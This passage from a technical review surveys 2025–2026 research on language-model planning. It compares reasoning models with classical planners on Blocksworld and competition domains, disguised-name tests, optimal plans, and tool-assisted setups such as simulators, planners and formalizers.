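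In one test, the group trained models on mazes that were each paired with an unrelated record. These models performed about as well as models trained on the right records, and they did better on some mazes unlike those in training.

So a model can benefit from training on intermediate text even when the text contains no valid reasoning about the problem. Writing extra text lets the model do more computation before it answers, and training may teach it to use this computation in ways that aren't visible in the text. Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that a row of dots didn't help, but they prompted their models without training them to use the dots.

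The results from QwQ are partly compatible with this. The base model's representations adapted when it merely read the text, and wrong representations sometimes helped as much as right ones. Neither finding requires every written step to be true. But other results suggest that content matters, since correct replacements worked better than shuffled ones, and the shared representations tracked what each action does in the puzzle, which would be difficult without text about the puzzle's rules.

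PDDL-Instruct's results suggest the same thing. On Mystery Blocksworld, Llama scored 64% when VAL explained each error during training and 49% when VAL said only whether an action was valid. With 100 problems per score, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 30. More accurate information about the steps seems to have improved the training. However, nobody checked whether the states the model wrote in the final test were correct, so its steps may not have matched its answers, as happened with the maze models.

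The two sets of experiments also differ in that the maze models learned a narrow task with a fixed format, whereas QwQ had to work out unfamiliar rules from a prompt. An irrelevant record might be enough for the maze task but useless for working out new rules. A direct test would be to repeat PDDL-Instruct with the explanations shuffled between problems, then test the model on a new set of disguised names. If the shuffled version did as well, the benefit would come from writing at length and not from learning to check preconditions.

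## Late 2025 and 2026: frontier models against classical planners

After o1-preview solved 97.8% of PlanBench's 600 Blocksworld problems, that set was too easy to show differences between the best models. Corrêa and colleagues used problems so large that many classical planners fail to solve them. In the first version of their study, from November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 205 of 360 problems and the planner LAMA solved 204. The revised version of May 2026, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, added newer models. The best and newest of them, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 245.

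### One prompt for every model

The problems cover eight domains from the learning track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, with 45 problems in each. The researchers generated new problems of about the same sizes as the competition's, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. In Blocksworld, the problems have between 5 and 477 blocks, and the longest plan that LAMA found has 1,194 actions.

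Every model received the same prompt, with the domain and the problem in PDDL. The prompt included two example problems from other domains, Gripper and Logistics, with only their finished plans. It ended with a request for only the plan and with a short checklist, which included the rule that each action must be allowed in the state where it is applied. Like PlanBench's standard prompt, it was not a chain-of-thought prompt. The models had one attempt and no tools, and VAL checked their plans.

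The planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. LAMA stopped at the first plan it found. The revised study also included a newer planner, Scorpion Maidu. The disguised versions replace every name with a random string.

| Solver | Ordinary names | Disguised names | Share lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
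| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about twelve times as many ordinary problems as GPT-4.1, a plain model, and better prompting can't explain the difference because both got the same prompt. But the prompt asked for the plan alone, which probably held GPT-4.1 back, since a plain model can reason at length only in its answer, while a reasoning model does so beforehand. GPT-4.1 had solved 92% of four-block puzzles when a chain-of-thought prompt let it write out its steps, so with such a prompt it might have solved more than the 20 problems it solved here. The comparison between reasoning models doesn't have this problem, and there Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems to DeepSeek-R1's 157.

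The models in the first version also wrote several valid plans of more than 500 actions. A model with a constant error rate must get about 99.86% of its actions right to have a 50% chance of completing a 500-action plan. In 2024, o1-preview solved only about a quarter of Blocksworld problems that needed 20 to 40 actions.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Scorpion Maidu is much less certain. If the two results were independent samples, chance alone would produce a lead of 11 problems more than a third of the time. When the names were disguised, Scorpion Maidu solved three more problems than Gemini. The word "rival" in the paper's title seems about right for the number of problems solved.

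Corrêa and colleagues describe language models as orders of magnitude less efficient than classical planners and do not claim that the models can replace them. The planner LAMA ran on a single processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs an estimated 1,000 GiB or more of graphics-card memory. The experiments cost about $9 for DeepSeek-R1 and $100 for GPT-5, or roughly 14 cents per problem for GPT-5 if the $100 covers both versions of the 360 problems.

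### Where GPT-5 caught up with LAMA

The totals hide large differences between domains. The first version of the study gives these results, with the number of ordinary problems solved before the slash and the number of disguised problems after it:

| Domain (45 problems each) | Task | LAMA | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld | Rebuild stacks of blocks | 28 / 28 | 19 / 3 | 21 / 28 | 21 / 12 |
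| Childsnack | Serve sandwiches, respecting allergies | 18 / 18 | 33 / 28 | 38 / 25 | 38 / 33 |
| Floortile | Paint floor tiles in a pattern | 10 / 10 | 5 / 0 | 6 / 5 | 10 / 3 |
| Miconic | Carry passengers in a lift | 45 / 45 | 27 / 14 | 23 / 9 | 35 / 28 |
| Rovers | Collect samples and images with rovers | 34 / 34 | 9 / 5 | 6 / 8 | 14 / 10 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto goal squares | 21 / 21 | 10 / 0 | 9 / 5 | 15 / 7 |
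| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 15 / 15 | 38 / 34 | 30 / 39 | 45 / 38 |
| Transport | Deliver packages with vehicles | 33 / 33 | 16 / 9 | 22 / 27 | 27 / 21 |

GPT-5 tied with LAMA overall because of its results in Childsnack and Spanner, where it solved 83 problems and LAMA solved 33. In the other six domains combined, LAMA solved 171 and GPT-5 solved 122.

The Spanner domain shows how a language model can beat a planner. A worker walks along a one-way path to a gate, and each spanner can tighten only one nut. Picking up every spanner on the way solves every problem, and a model that finds this rule doesn't need to search. LAMA searches, guided partly by an estimate of the distance to the goal that ignores the facts each action deletes. Under that simplification, one spanner can tighten all the nuts, so the estimate doesn't favor picking up the others, and the worker can't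 go back for them later.

So a solver could score higher than LAMA. In Blocksworld, too, a short program using the universal method would solve all 45 problems. LAMA solved 28 because it is a general planner and doesn't have that method built in. GPT-5 solved only 21, though its training data surely included many descriptions of the method. Its failures may well come from errors in carrying out the method over dozens or hundreds of blocks, but the scores alone can't show this.

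Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 28 of 45 Blocksworld problems with random strings in place of the ordinary names, compared with 21 with the ordinary names. There is no obvious reason why random strings would help, and with one attempt per problem, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in seven.

### Recognising a domain without its names

GPT-4 lost nearly all of its Blocksworld score when PlanBench changed the names, and o1-preview lost 62% of its score when random strings replaced them. On much harder problems from eight domains, renaming lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 6%, or 14 problems. A drop of that size would occur by chance about one time in four.

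This may be partly because the model recognised four of the eight domains (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport) despite the disguise.

Recognition can't account for the whole score, however. The four recognised domains contain only 180 problems, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 disguised ones. Even if it solved all 180, it must have solved at least 51 in the four domains it did not recognise, using a formal description in which random strings replaced the familiar names. This is strong evidence, at least for this model, against the view that language models plan only by adapting familiar text.

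Results for the earlier models are more mixed. In the four domains that Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised, GPT-5 fell from 73 solved problems to 43 when the domains were disguised, a loss of 41%. In the other four it fell from 132 to 109, a loss of 17%. The gap was wider for DeepSeek-R1. If recognition were protecting these two models' scores, they should have lost less in the recognisable domains. One explanation is that they relied heavily on the names in well-known domains and failed to recognise the domains without them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, solved seven more problems in the recognisable domains and 16 fewer in the rest.

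Gemini 3.1 Pro used more reasoning tokens on disguised problems than on ordinary ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's use had also risen substantially in the first version. Two models with equal scores on ordinary and disguised problems may therefore differ a lot in how many tokens they use on the disguised ones.

### Why other disguised tests look worse

In the October 2026 renaming experiment, the plain model Qwen 2.5-72B fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. This relative loss of 41% is about the same as DeepSeek-R1's, but the experiment used only 40 Blocksworld problems that needed at most ten actions.

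*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* also limited each answer to 2,048 tokens and told the model to reason through the state changes but return only the final actions. By comparison, QwQ-32B, the reasoning model from the previous section, averaged about 16,000 tokens per disguised puzzle. A non-reasoning model that isn't allowed to write out its steps has little chance to figure out what unfamiliar names mean.

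Only the comparison between versions of the same 40 problems deserves much weight. In separate samples of 40, the same Qwen model solved 30.0% of the ordinary problems and 35.0% of the disguised ones, reversing the gap. A smaller Qwen model fell from 40.0% to zero, and Gemma 2 9B fell from 40.0% to 27.5%. None of the four models in this part of the study solved any Logistics problem. The paper opens by citing a 2023 finding that frontier models solve fewer than 3% of standard planning problems. This was no longer true of frontier models in October 2026. The paper tests no frontier models and makes no claims about them.

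Some models have also become much better at solving PlanBench's own Mystery problems. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 600 of these problems as a baseline for another method. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 solved none, while DeepSeek-R1 solved 43.3%, Claude 4.6 solved 60.5% and Zhipu's GLM-5 solved 82.0%.

GPT-5.2 solved only 6.2%, which probably understates its ability, since o1-preview had reached 52.8% on Mystery Blocksworld in 2024. GPT-5.2 may have run with little or no reasoning, or the software may have failed to read its answers. GLM-5's results are also odd, because it solved only 23.2% of the Logistics problems in the same study. These baselines show that a high score on Mystery Blocksworld is now possible, but they are a poor basis for ranking the models.

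### Shortest plans

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (April 2026), Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether Gemini 3 Pro also finds the shortest plan. They used a class of Blocksworld problems for which a formula gives the length of the shortest plan.

Each problem has many towers. The goal is a new tower made of certain target blocks, no two of which start in the same tower. The target that belongs at the bottom already stands on the table. Each block on top of a target takes two actions to remove, and each target except the bottom one takes two actions to move into place. The shortest plan therefore has this many actions:

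2 × (number of blocks on top of targets) + 2 × (number of targets − 1)

With two, zero and three blocks on top of the three targets, the minimum is 2 × 5 + 2 × 2 = 14 actions. A solver reaches this minimum if it removes only the blocks in its way and builds the goal tower from the bottom up. The universal method from May 2024, which takes every tower apart, would use many unnecessary actions here.

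The prompt contained the rules in PDDL and one solved problem. In the series with a growing number of targets, Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for problems with more than 100 targets. LAMA failed or gave increasingly long plans beyond about 25 targets. A* with the LM-Cut heuristic, a search method that guarantees a shortest plan whenever it finishes, solved none of the problems within its 60-second limit.

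The abstract says that language models "track theoretical optimality limits with near-perfect precision", but in this series Gemini produced a valid plan for about 58% of the problems and a shortest plan for only 21%. Nearly two-thirds of its valid plans were therefore longer than necessary. Perhaps most were only slightly too long, which would be hard to see on a graph of plan length. But the figures don't fit the claim that the model moves from perfect plans straight to complete failure.

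A harder series put two target blocks in each tower, so a solver had to consider the order in which it would need them. Gemini still solved about 58%, but only 10% with a shortest plan, and its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that the model uses an efficient strategy for independent towers and a wasteful one when the towers interact. That seems plausible, because such interactions are the main reason shortest Blocksworld plans are hard to find, and the simpler series removes them.

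The comparison with planners is also weaker than it looks. The planners had one minute here and 30 minutes in the competition-domain study. Unlike Gemini, the LM-Cut search has to prove that no shorter plan exists. A program written for this class of problems could apply the rule directly and would always find a shortest plan.

Bohnet and colleagues also rewrote the problems as abstract changes to a graph, without mentioning blocks. This goes further than replacing names, because the description no longer resembles Blocksworld in form. Gemini 3 Pro still found shortest plans for many of these problems, but it began to fail at around 90 targets and failed consistently beyond 150. Its successes support the finding that recent models can work from unfamiliar rules.

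Their paper overstates one result from the 2025 study, crediting its models with valid plans for Blocksworld problems of up to 477 blocks and with plans of 1,194 actions. The largest problem in the set had 477 blocks, and LAMA's longest plan had 1,194 actions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved 21 of the 45 ordinary Blocksworld problems.

### Nine models against Fast Downward

Goebel and Zips found a much clearer lead for classical planners in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (September 2025), which compared nine models with Fast Downward on 93 problems from five domains. Fast Downward solved 91 problems, while the two best models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, each solved 59 (63.4%).

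| Domain | Problems | Fast Downward | o1 | Claude 3.7 with thinking | Claude 3.7 without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| Elevator | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Satellite | 20 | 20 | 14 | 17 | 17 |
| Barman | 14 | 14 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Tidybot | 19 | 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Much of the difference from the later results comes from the models, which date from June 2024 to February 2025, but the choice of problems matters at least as much. These problems come from competitions between 2000 and 2014, and Fast Downward can solve almost all of them within its ten-minute limit, so no model could have beaten it by more than two problems. LAMA failed on 43% of the problems in the 2023 competition domains, which left enough unsolved for the models to overtake it.

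o1, o3-mini and Claude with thinking matched Fast Downward on Blocksworld, where the planner's plans averaged 27 actions. The problems had been public for more than two decades, so some of that success could be due to recall.

Nearly all the models' failures were in three domains, with the worst results in Barman and Tidybot. In Barman, a robot mixes drinks with glasses that must be clean and empty before it fills them, and each hand can hold only one thing. Fast Downward's plans for Barman averaged 99 actions. On average, o1 produced about 45 valid actions before its plan broke a rule or ended, and Claude with thinking produced about 21. In Tidybot, robots clear up a house where objects block one another. The models failed there even though Fast Downward's plans averaged only 40 actions, so plan length can't fully explain the failures.

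Goebel and Zips asked every model for an overview of its reasoning, then a list of actions with a reason after each. Wei and colleagues had found in 2022 that reasoning placed after an answer does not improve it, so this format probably helped less than it appears to. Claude solved only five more problems with thinking mode on, four of them in Blocksworld. A difference of five out of 93 could easily be luck, though Goebel and Zips treat it as evidence that reasoning helps.

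### Pushing one box down a corridor

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reports the most discouraging recent result, on the simplest problem. It reduces the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban to a straight corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and one box between them. The solution is to keep moving in the same direction until the box reaches the goal. The researchers tested corridor lengths from 5 to 100 in four orientations, with eight attempts at each of the 80 maps.

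DeepSeek-R1, GPT-oss 120B and GPT-5-mini all became unreliable when the solution needed more than about 25 moves. The January 2026 paper suggests "a fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity". Such a constraint is hard to reconcile with valid plans of over 500 actions in the competition domains.

The corridor tests counting. The model sees a map drawn in text characters and must write exactly the right number of identical moves. Monti and colleagues explain that small chances of losing count add up over a long corridor, so accuracy falls even though there is nothing to plan. The models did worse on vertical corridors, where every square is on a new line, although turning a map on its side doesn't change the plan.

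A PDDL problem avoids this difficulty because it names every square and lists which squares are next to each other. A model can follow the names one by one without needing to know how long the corridor is. When GPT-5-mini had to write such a description from the map and pass it to a planner, it still often got the length wrong, so the planner solved a different problem.

The study also capped each answer at 32,768 tokens, including the reasoning, whereas Corrêa and colleagues set no limit beyond the provider's own. On long corridors, the models often repeated the same move or thought until they reached the cap. A higher cap might have led to more correct answers, but a model stuck in a loop would probably have kept repeating itself.

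The result still suggests that when a plan depends on reading a drawing or a long row of symbols, a frontier model might misread the map even if it can solve the formal problem. Monti and colleagues call their corridors mainly a sanity check and acknowledge that success or failure on them may not carry over to richer problems. Ordinary Sokoban, with walls and several boxes, remains hard for other reasons. GPT-5 solved 15 of the 45 competition problems, and only seven when they were disguised.

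## 2025 and 2026: what prompts and tools add to reasoning models

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved its 245 competition problems with a prompt that asked only for a plan and gave no method. Reasoning models now write out the states, preconditions and abandoned attempts that researchers once put into GPT-4's prompts by hand. Prompts and tools can still help these models, but the effects vary widely. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, the effect of adding a planner ranged from a loss of 58 percentage points to a gain of 93.

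### Thinking, with and without a notebook

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on ACPBench-Hard, a set of 1,040 open-ended questions about problems from 13 PDDL domains. The questions are split evenly across eight tasks, and most don't require a whole plan. A model might have to list every action that the current state allows, or find the first faulty step in a plan. The models have public weights and at most 27 billion parameters, so none is a frontier model.

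Each model answered in up to three conditions. In the direct condition, the solved examples in the prompt contained only final answers, and thinking mode, which makes the model reason at length before answering, was off. In the chain-of-thought condition, the examples included reasoning steps and thinking mode was on. In the third condition, the model worked as an agent that could read and write files. It had to keep lists of states to explore, states already visited, dead ends and possible answers, much as a search program would.

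On 800 of the questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 47.8% with direct answers, 62.0% with chain of thought and 53.6% with the files. The 14-point gain from chain of thought is weak evidence about prompting, because both the examples and the thinking mode changed. A run in thinking mode with answer-only examples would have separated the two effects.

In another test, Huang and colleagues isolated the effect of the prompt by comparing their general chain-of-thought prompt with one that explicitly asked for reasoning about the problem as a whole, such as working out which facts can ever become true. The specific prompt gave no consistent benefit on the tasks that need this kind of reasoning. It helped most of the Qwen models but hurt all three Gemma models, and it raised the smaller Granite model's accuracy by 7.2 points but lowered the larger one's by 2.3.

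The files didn't help much either. Of the eight models that could use them properly, seven did no better than with chain of thought alone. One printed failure suggests why. The model had to name an action that could never become possible in a Logistics problem. It assumed that the aeroplane's starting location was the only airport, although the problem listed three, and so named a flight that was possible immediately. It had written a note to check for other airports but never did. The files helped the model remember its conclusions, but it got no feedback that one of them was wrong.

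### One planning ability or two

Huang and colleagues argue that these questions draw on two separate abilities. They use item response theory, a method from educational testing in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between a person's ability θ and a question's difficulty b:

p = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

In their preferred version, each model has two abilities, each question has two difficulties, and the chances multiply:

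p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Suppose a model's first ability is 2 above the question's first difficulty, but its second ability is 2 below the second difficulty. Its chance of success is about 0.88 × 0.12, or roughly 10%. If strength in one ability could make up for weakness in the other, the two gaps would cancel out and the chance would be 50%.

The first ability, which they call operational reasoning, is working out what the current state allows and what an action changes. The second, structural enumeration, is working out what can happen anywhere in the problem. Larger models and thinking mode improved the first but barely changed the second. On the quarter of questions that were hardest for structural enumeration, Qwen3.5-27B scored 5.5% with chain of thought and 1% with the files.

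The statistical evidence for two abilities is weaker than it first appears. The two-ability version predicted 86.1% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 84.7% for the single-ability version. Huang and colleagues also rely on two standard scores, AIC and BIC, which penalise a statistical model for extra parameters. BIC's penalty grows with the sample size, and their published values imply a sample of nine, the number of language models in that analysis. If the sample were instead the 27 combinations of language model and condition, BIC would favour a single ability. AIC, whose penalty doesn't depend on sample size, favours two.

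Their experiments with different kinds of help are more informative. In one, Qwen3.5-27B wrote a Python program to search the problem's states. In another, the prompt contained a computed list of everything reachable from the starting state. In a third, the model analysed its failures and tried again.

| Task (130 questions each) | Chain of thought | Own search program | Computed list | Failure analysis |
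| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which facts can become true | 56.9% | 35.4% | 70.0% | 63.1% |
| Name a fact that every valid plan must make true | 53.8% | 22.3% | 52.3% | 65.4% |
| Name an action that can never become possible | 6.9% | 7.7% | 10.0% | 7.7% |
| List the actions allowed now | 39.2% | 27.7% | 43.8% | 46.9% |
| State what an action changes | 76.2% | 13.1% | 74.6% | 82.3% |
| Find a plan's first faulty step | 93.1% | 55.4% | 94.6% | 96.2% |

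Writing a program lowered the score on five of the six tasks, usually because the model described the problem incorrectly and the program then searched the wrong problem. The program's search was correct on 325 of the 1,040 questions, and the final answer was correct on all 325.

The computed list raised the score on the first task by 13 points. A false list lowered it by about 23 points, which shows that the model was using the information. But the list hardly helped with the other two tasks that supposedly depend on the second ability. Failure analysis helped with all six tasks, and its largest gain was on one of those two. This conflicts with the conclusion that the second ability improves only when the list is supplied from outside. The division between local questions and questions about the whole problem still seems useful, but the results in the last three columns don't fit it very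 well.

### A simulator for Claude Haiku

Unlike a notebook, a simulator can give the model a correct account of the current state. In *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026) built one for Claude Haiku 4.5. The model could perform one action, see the resulting state, ask which actions were possible and return to the start at any time. They tested it on 102 competition Blocksworld problems, with a limit of 180 seconds each.

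| Method | Solved | Ran out of time | Gave up | Average tokens per problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haiku, whole plans | 65 (63.7%) | 37 | 0 | 28,488 |
| Haiku with the simulator | 68 (66.7%) | 28 | 6 | 169,864 |
| Fast Downward | 87 (85.3%) | 15 | 0 | none |

The runs with the simulator solved three more problems but used about 14.4 million more tokens in total and 5.7 times as many per solution. Göbel and colleagues ran each method only once, and chance could easily produce a difference of three problems.

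However, the method without the simulator also had help. Göbel and colleagues call it "direct" planning, but a validator checked every complete plan. If the plan failed, Haiku received the original prompt again, with no error message, until time ran out. It typically needed two attempts on the problems it solved and made 15 on those it didn't. GPT-4 had gained a lot from retries of this kind. Haiku's 63.7% therefore includes the benefit of a sound verifier, and its single-attempt score must be lower.

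The small gain shows that knowing each step is legal can help very little. In the three-block problem from the first section, C is on A, B is on the table, and the goal is A on B on C. A simulator would accept "pick up B" and then "stack B on C" and correctly report the new state, but it wouldn't warn the model that A is now at the bottom of a three-block tower. A check on the whole plan can report that A is not on B and determine whether the model has finished.

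Göbel and colleagues explain the result in a similar way. They compare their agent with programming agents, which receive failed tests and error messages that show where the code went wrong. In the simulator, the model has to judge its own progress, and it wrongly declared six problems unsolvable. Every Blocksworld problem with a consistent goal has a solution, and Haiku found valid plans for four of those six when it wrote whole plans instead.

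They describe the simulator's feedback as "self-assessed", which is a little misleading because the feedback comes from outside the model and is accurate. However, it doesn't indicate how far the current state is from the goal. They suggest adding an estimate of that distance after each action, which would be a good test of their explanation.

The time limit is another possible explanation. Haiku had to make a separate call for every action, and some of these problems need well over 100 actions, so some of the 28 runs that timed out might have succeeded with more time. Both explanations could be true, and repeating the experiment with a longer limit would help separate them.

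Göbel and colleagues chose Haiku to keep costs down and didn't test a frontier reasoning model. Whole-plan checks with error messages had helped o1-preview far more on larger Blocksworld problems. An agent can also use both kinds of tool. The Blocksworld agent in *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) writes a complete plan, has a tool verify it and corrects any errors before it starts to move blocks.

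Fast Downward solved far more problems overall, but Haiku's two methods together solved five of the 15 problems on which the planner ran out of time, including one with a 186-action plan. A system that ran all three methods would have solved 92 of the 102 problems.

### Handing the search to a planner

A model can also describe the problem and leave the search to a planner. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, built a system that does this from an English description. A language model first turns the description into a structured summary of the objects, goals and constraints, and then into a PDDL domain and problem. A planner such as Fast Downward then tries to solve the problem.

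If something goes wrong, a coordinating model reads the error messages and chooses a specialised repair prompt, such as one for fixing PDDL syntax or one for comparing the constraints with the original request. The coordinator can also write a new prompt for the particular problem. After at most four rounds of repair, a model translates the planner's answer back into English.

La Malfa and colleagues compared this system with the same models working alone on four sets of PlanBench problems. The problems include Depots, a domain that combines the trucks of Logistics with the stacking of Blocksworld.

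| Problems | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depots | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Logistics | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3% | 100% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Logistics with misleading names | 7.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.3% |

Two smaller models fell between these extremes. GPT-5-mini's average rose from 76.6% to 91.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 74.7% to 89.7%.

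Without the planner, GPT-5.4 averages about 28%, suspiciously far below the 77% of the smaller GPT-5-mini. La Malfa and colleagues don't state how much reasoning they allowed GPT-5.4, and it may have done very little. If so, its large gain with the planner shows what a planner adds to a model that isn't reasoning at length, and is weaker evidence about reasoning models.

### When there is no room to improve

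Gemini 3 Flash gained almost nothing from the planner, but it already solved nearly 98% of the problems alone, so even a perfect tool could have added only about two points. Because of this ceiling effect, the small gain doesn't show that the planner was useless to the model.

One way to allow for it is to calculate the share of failures that a tool removes:

(score with the tool − score without it) / (100 − score without it)

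This share is 64% (15.0 / 23.4) for GPT-5-mini and 59% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The formula doesn't make the Gemini 3 Flash result reliable, because so few failures are left that a change in one or two answers would alter the share greatly.

Scoring errors add to the problem. La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge whether each final plan, in English, matched a reference plan. When they repeated the judging on the same GPT-5.4 answers, the scores for the model alone changed by 6 to 10 points, depending on the domain. Variation that large would hide a two-point gain. The judge might also reject a valid plan because it differs from the reference. VAL would have given the same correct verdict every time, at least for answers that software could translate into PDDL.

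Harder problems give tools more room to help. On Floortile and Childsnack, two of the competition domains from the previous section, the same system helped the smaller models much more than it had on PlanBench:

| Model | Floortile, alone | Floortile, with planner | Childsnack, alone | Childsnack, with planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 26.0% | 68.7% | 0% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.5% | 53.8% | 5.2% | 53.3% |

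The models and system that made these gains of 34 to 48 points had gained 15 points on PlanBench, so a tool can look much more useful on one test than on another.

A planner can also make results worse. On Sokoban corridors 90 to 100 squares long, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 78% alone and 20% with the planner, while Gemini 3 Flash fell from 76% to 68%. GPT-5 improved slightly, from 34% to 40%. Corridors require almost no search, so the planner has little to do. But the model has to copy a long map into PDDL to use it, which is probably where the errors came from, as in Monti and colleagues' tests.

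### Checking the description

A planner can't correct a faulty description of the problem. In *Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models*, Saraiva and Kirste tried to prevent such faults by having software check the description as the model builds it. The model declares objects, starting facts and goals through tool calls, and the software rejects any entry that breaks the domain's rules, such as a fact about an object that doesn't exist. When the description is complete, a planner searches for a plan.

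The tests used 2,550 problems from Blocksworld, Logistics and Rovers, always with a correct domain supplied. The 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 described all but six problems correctly, compared with 180 errors when it wrote the PDDL as ordinary text. For the open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B, errors fell from 141 to 15. With either model, the planner then produced valid plans for over 99% of the problems, including Blocksworld problems with 20 blocks.

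Feedback on single steps worked here, although it had done little for Haiku. One reason is that the planner does the search, so the model only has to describe the problem faithfully and never has to judge whether it is getting closer to a goal. Some mistakes in a description are visible immediately, whereas a legal action in a plan can still fail to lead to the goal.

The checks can't fully explain the improvement, though. The software rejected only 1,612 of 92,845 tool calls, and it can't detect a well-formed mistake, such as a goal that names the wrong block. Building descriptions piece by piece doesn't seem essential either, because when the model used a tool that accepts the entire problem at once, 1,590 of 1,598 descriptions were correct. The text-writing version used a different format as well as lacking the checks, so the structured format may account for much of the improvement.

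### Models that solve the problem anyway

When a reasoning model works with a planner, it isn't always clear which one found the answer. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,000 answers from three reasoning models whose full reasoning is available. The tasks were Blocksworld, logic puzzles and two kinds of scheduling. The prompt told the models to write a program and leave the solving to it.

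For Blocksworld, the program was either PDDL for a planner or Python. For the other tasks, it was either Python or a set of constraints for Z3, a logic solver. In a seating puzzle, for example, the constraints might be that Ann sits to the left of Bob and that Cy isn't in the first chair. Z3, rather than the model, then finds seat numbers that satisfy every constraint.

In 85% of the answers, the model did some of that work anyway, by trying or ruling out possible values in its reasoning. Those passages made up 24% of all reasoning tokens. Amonkar and colleagues used another language model to label the passages, and its labels matched a human's on 103 of 110 test paragraphs.

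Most programs then solved the problem from scratch, so the extra reasoning was largely wasted. About 9% of the programs that ran took at least part of the answer from the model's reasoning, and 47 just printed an answer the model had already found. When the reasoning had reached a wrong answer, all 19 programs that printed an answer failed, while 32% of the 84 that searched independently were correct.

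The problem was smallest for Blocksworld in PDDL. About half of those answers contained some solving, but solving made up only 4% of the reasoning on average. When the models had to write Python, and so program the search themselves, the share was 16 points higher. Part of this difference may come from the PDDL prompt, which already included a correct file for the starting state and goal. Still, the planner seems to do most of the planning when a reasoning model writes PDDL for this kind of problem.

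Warning the models not to solve the problem themselves reduced such solving by only about a quarter. In the scheduling tasks, Amonkar and colleagues also replaced every name, time and place with a placeholder, supplying the real values only when the program ran. This removed 97% of the solving without lowering accuracy. A similar system for Blocksworld could keep the starting state and goal out of the prompt and pass them directly to the planner. The model would then need to describe only the rules, which are the same for every problem in the domain.
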